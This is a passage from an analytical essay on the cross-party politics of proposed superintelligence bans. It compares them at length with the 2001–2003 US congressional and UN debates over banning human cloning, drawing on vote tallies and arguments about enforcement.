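Perhaps a ban attracted both sides because nobody powerful put much effort into fighting it. The industry could have. García Martínez cited a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, and companies and investors pledged up to $200 million to two super PACs in August 2025. But the industry used its money mainly against people who wanted ordinary regulation. According to TheZvi, Krishnan had said that he did not expect even AGI any time soon, and someone who believes that has little reason to work hard to stop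 a ban. Bannon complained to Blaze Media that AI was the most important thing in human history and "you can't get anybody to talk about it".

On this view, opposition should grow as a ban becomes more likely. The attacks by Trump and Speaker Mike Johnson in September 2026 roughly fit that timing, but Trump was reacting to AI executives who wanted to slow down, and Sanders and Casar had not yet published their bill. Ball and Krishnan's quick response to a single sentence with no legal force is also strange on this view. People inside the industry had worried about public refusal as well. Daniel Kokotajlo remembered colleagues at OpenAI saying the company had to "sell the public on AGI" or people would be angry and not let it be built.

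The explanation is also incomplete, because a lack of opponents can make it safer for a conservative to sign the statement but does not make anyone want to. It explains the quiet reaction in 2025 much better than it explains why people signed.

### Human cloning in Congress, 2001–2003

Congress had once before considered banning a technology that almost all its members found repugnant. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Members of both parties soon wanted to outlaw human cloning, but they spent years disagreeing about how far the law should go.

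Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, and Bart Stupak, a Michigan Democrat, proposed a bill that would have made it a crime to create a cloned human embryo for any purpose, including medical research, with up to ten years in prison. James Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Peter Deutsch, a Florida Democrat, proposed a narrower ban that covered only cloning to start a pregnancy. Researchers could still have made cloned embryos if they registered with the government. Speaking about cloned children, Greenwood told the House on 31 July 2001, "We agree. It is unanimous" (Congressional Record, 2001). The House then rejected his version and passed Weldon's.

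The House voted on both ideas again in February 2003. The party figures for the 2001 votes combine the official roll calls with *House Votes to Criminalize*, from the cell biologists' society ASCB, and *Human Cloning Ban*, a tally by the anti-abortion group Human Life Action. The 2003 figures come from ProPublica's *House Vote 37* and *House Vote 39*. Independents account for the small differences in the totals.

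| Vote (for–against) | Republicans | Democrats | Whole House |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow ban, 2001 | 25–194 | 153–53 | 178–249 |
| Full ban, 2001 | 200–19 | 63–143 | 265–162 |
| Narrow ban, 2003 | 23–195 | 151–35 | 174–231 |
| Full ban, 2003 | 198–16 | 42–139 | 241–155 |

In 2001 the full ban on human cloning won 91% of the Republicans who voted and 31% of the Democrats. In 2003 the Democratic share fell to 23%. The drop may not mean much, because 38 members missed that vote, and Human Life Action's *Human Cloning Prohibition Act* describes the two results as virtually the same. Both parties opposed cloning people, but they split sharply in the votes on how to stop it.

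Much of the argument was about enforcement. Jim Sensenbrenner, a Wisconsin Republican, said the law had to forbid cloned embryos themselves, because once laboratories held stocks of them, someone could implant one in secret and officials could do nothing about it. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, answered that this amounted to saying people would break the law, and that by the same logic Congress would have to ban petri dishes. John Conyers, a Michigan Democrat, called the bill "half right" and "half wrong", and warned that it would keep out a foreign cancer cure developed with cloning.

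The dispute over superintelligence has the same structure. MIRI would ban large training runs well below superintelligence because inspectors might not recognise the dangerous system in time. Sensenbrenner reasoned similarly about embryos. People who want AI for medicine can reply much as Conyers did. People who agree that nobody should build superintelligence can still disagree about how much other AI work a ban should cover, and the parties divided over a similar question in the cloning debate.

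Neither version reached a vote in the Senate. California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans ‘Appear Dead’ in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon* reported in June 2002 that senators were about evenly divided, with around 12 undecided. Both bills then stalled because senators disagreed over which to vote on last. Sam Brownback, the Kansas Republican behind the full ban, feared that if it was voted down first, its supporters would settle for the narrow one. The House divided along the same lines in 2007 over another narrow ban, on cloning to start a pregnancy. Democrats voted 190 to 31 for it and Republicans 182 to 14 against, leaving it well short of the two-thirds it needed, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 439*.

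A proposed United Nations treaty on human cloning ran into the same problem. *Human Cloning*, a report for Congress (Johnson and Williams, 2004), describes a plan by France and Germany to ban the cloning of people first and discuss cloning for research later. At least 75 countries supported the plan, while at least 35, led by the United States and Spain, insisted on dealing with both together. In November 2003 the United Nations voted 80 to 79 to postpone the whole subject. A survey that month found that 23% of 192 countries had prohibited the cloning of people, nearly seven years after the announcement of Dolly, the cloned sheep. Andrea Miotti's example of rapid bans on cloning is therefore weaker evidence for a superintelligence treaty than it sounds.

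The cloning debate supports the idea that people can make the same demand for different reasons. President Bush's bioethics council unanimously opposed cloning to produce children, but Johnson and Williams noted that its members could not agree whether their objection was about safety or one of several moral principles. The council split on research cloning, with ten members for a four-year moratorium and seven against.

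The debate over human cloning is the best evidence that conservatives may prefer a ban to a regulator. Sensenbrenner complained that the Food and Drug Administration could not stop human cloning, only "begin to regulate it", and most Republicans voted against a system of registered researchers. But many of them believed that destroying an embryo was killing, which explains their votes at least as well.

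Some people took part in the debates over both cloning and superintelligence. Sanders, then in the House, voted with most Republicans and against most Democrats for the full cloning ban in 2001 and 2003. Joe Crowley and Brad Sherman voted for the narrow ban in 2001 and against the full one. Crowley later signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, and Sherman recommended MIRI's book to his colleagues.

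The debate over superintelligence differs from the 2001 debate over human cloning in several ways. The fight over cloned embryos followed the existing party divide on abortion, and AI has no equivalent. A pregnancy is also much easier to define and detect than superintelligence. The biotechnology industry wanted to do research and had no plans to sell cloned babies, whereas the largest AI companies say that superintelligence is their goal. Bush supported the full cloning ban, while Trump opposes restrictions on AI. No government in 2001 feared that China would gain a decisive advantage by cloning people. Most of these differences make a superintelligence ban harder to pass than a cloning ban, though the lack of an existing party divide makes it easier.

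### Explanations the evidence cannot separate

Support may have crossed party lines because the parties gave voters only weak cues, or because opponents were indifferent to the proposals. The two explanations predict nearly the same course of events, with little conflict in 2025 and more once a ban seemed a real possibility. Party leaders and the industry's allies became more hostile in the same few weeks of September 2026, so the timing does not help to choose between the explanations.

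The effects of detail, political risk and sponsorship also cannot be separated in the American cases. The Sanders–Casar bill was more specific than the October statement, riskier to support, and sponsored by two progressives. Any of these differences could have deterred Republicans. The British letter is more useful because it concerned a real ban and had many signers, but they knew that the bill had almost no chance of becoming law, so supporting it may have been less risky than it appears.

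Distrust of technology companies may be one of several converging reasons for support rather than a competing explanation. Recruitment is hard to separate from either explanation, because organisers naturally approached people who already had a motive to agree. A list of signers cannot show how many equally prominent people refused, and neither the Future of Life Institute nor ControlAI has published the names of everyone it asked.

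Later polls could partly settle which explanation is right. If Republican voters turn against a ban while the industry is still spending elsewhere, party cues will look like the better explanation. If their support falls only after companies start advertising against a ban, the earlier indifference of the ban's opponents probably mattered more.
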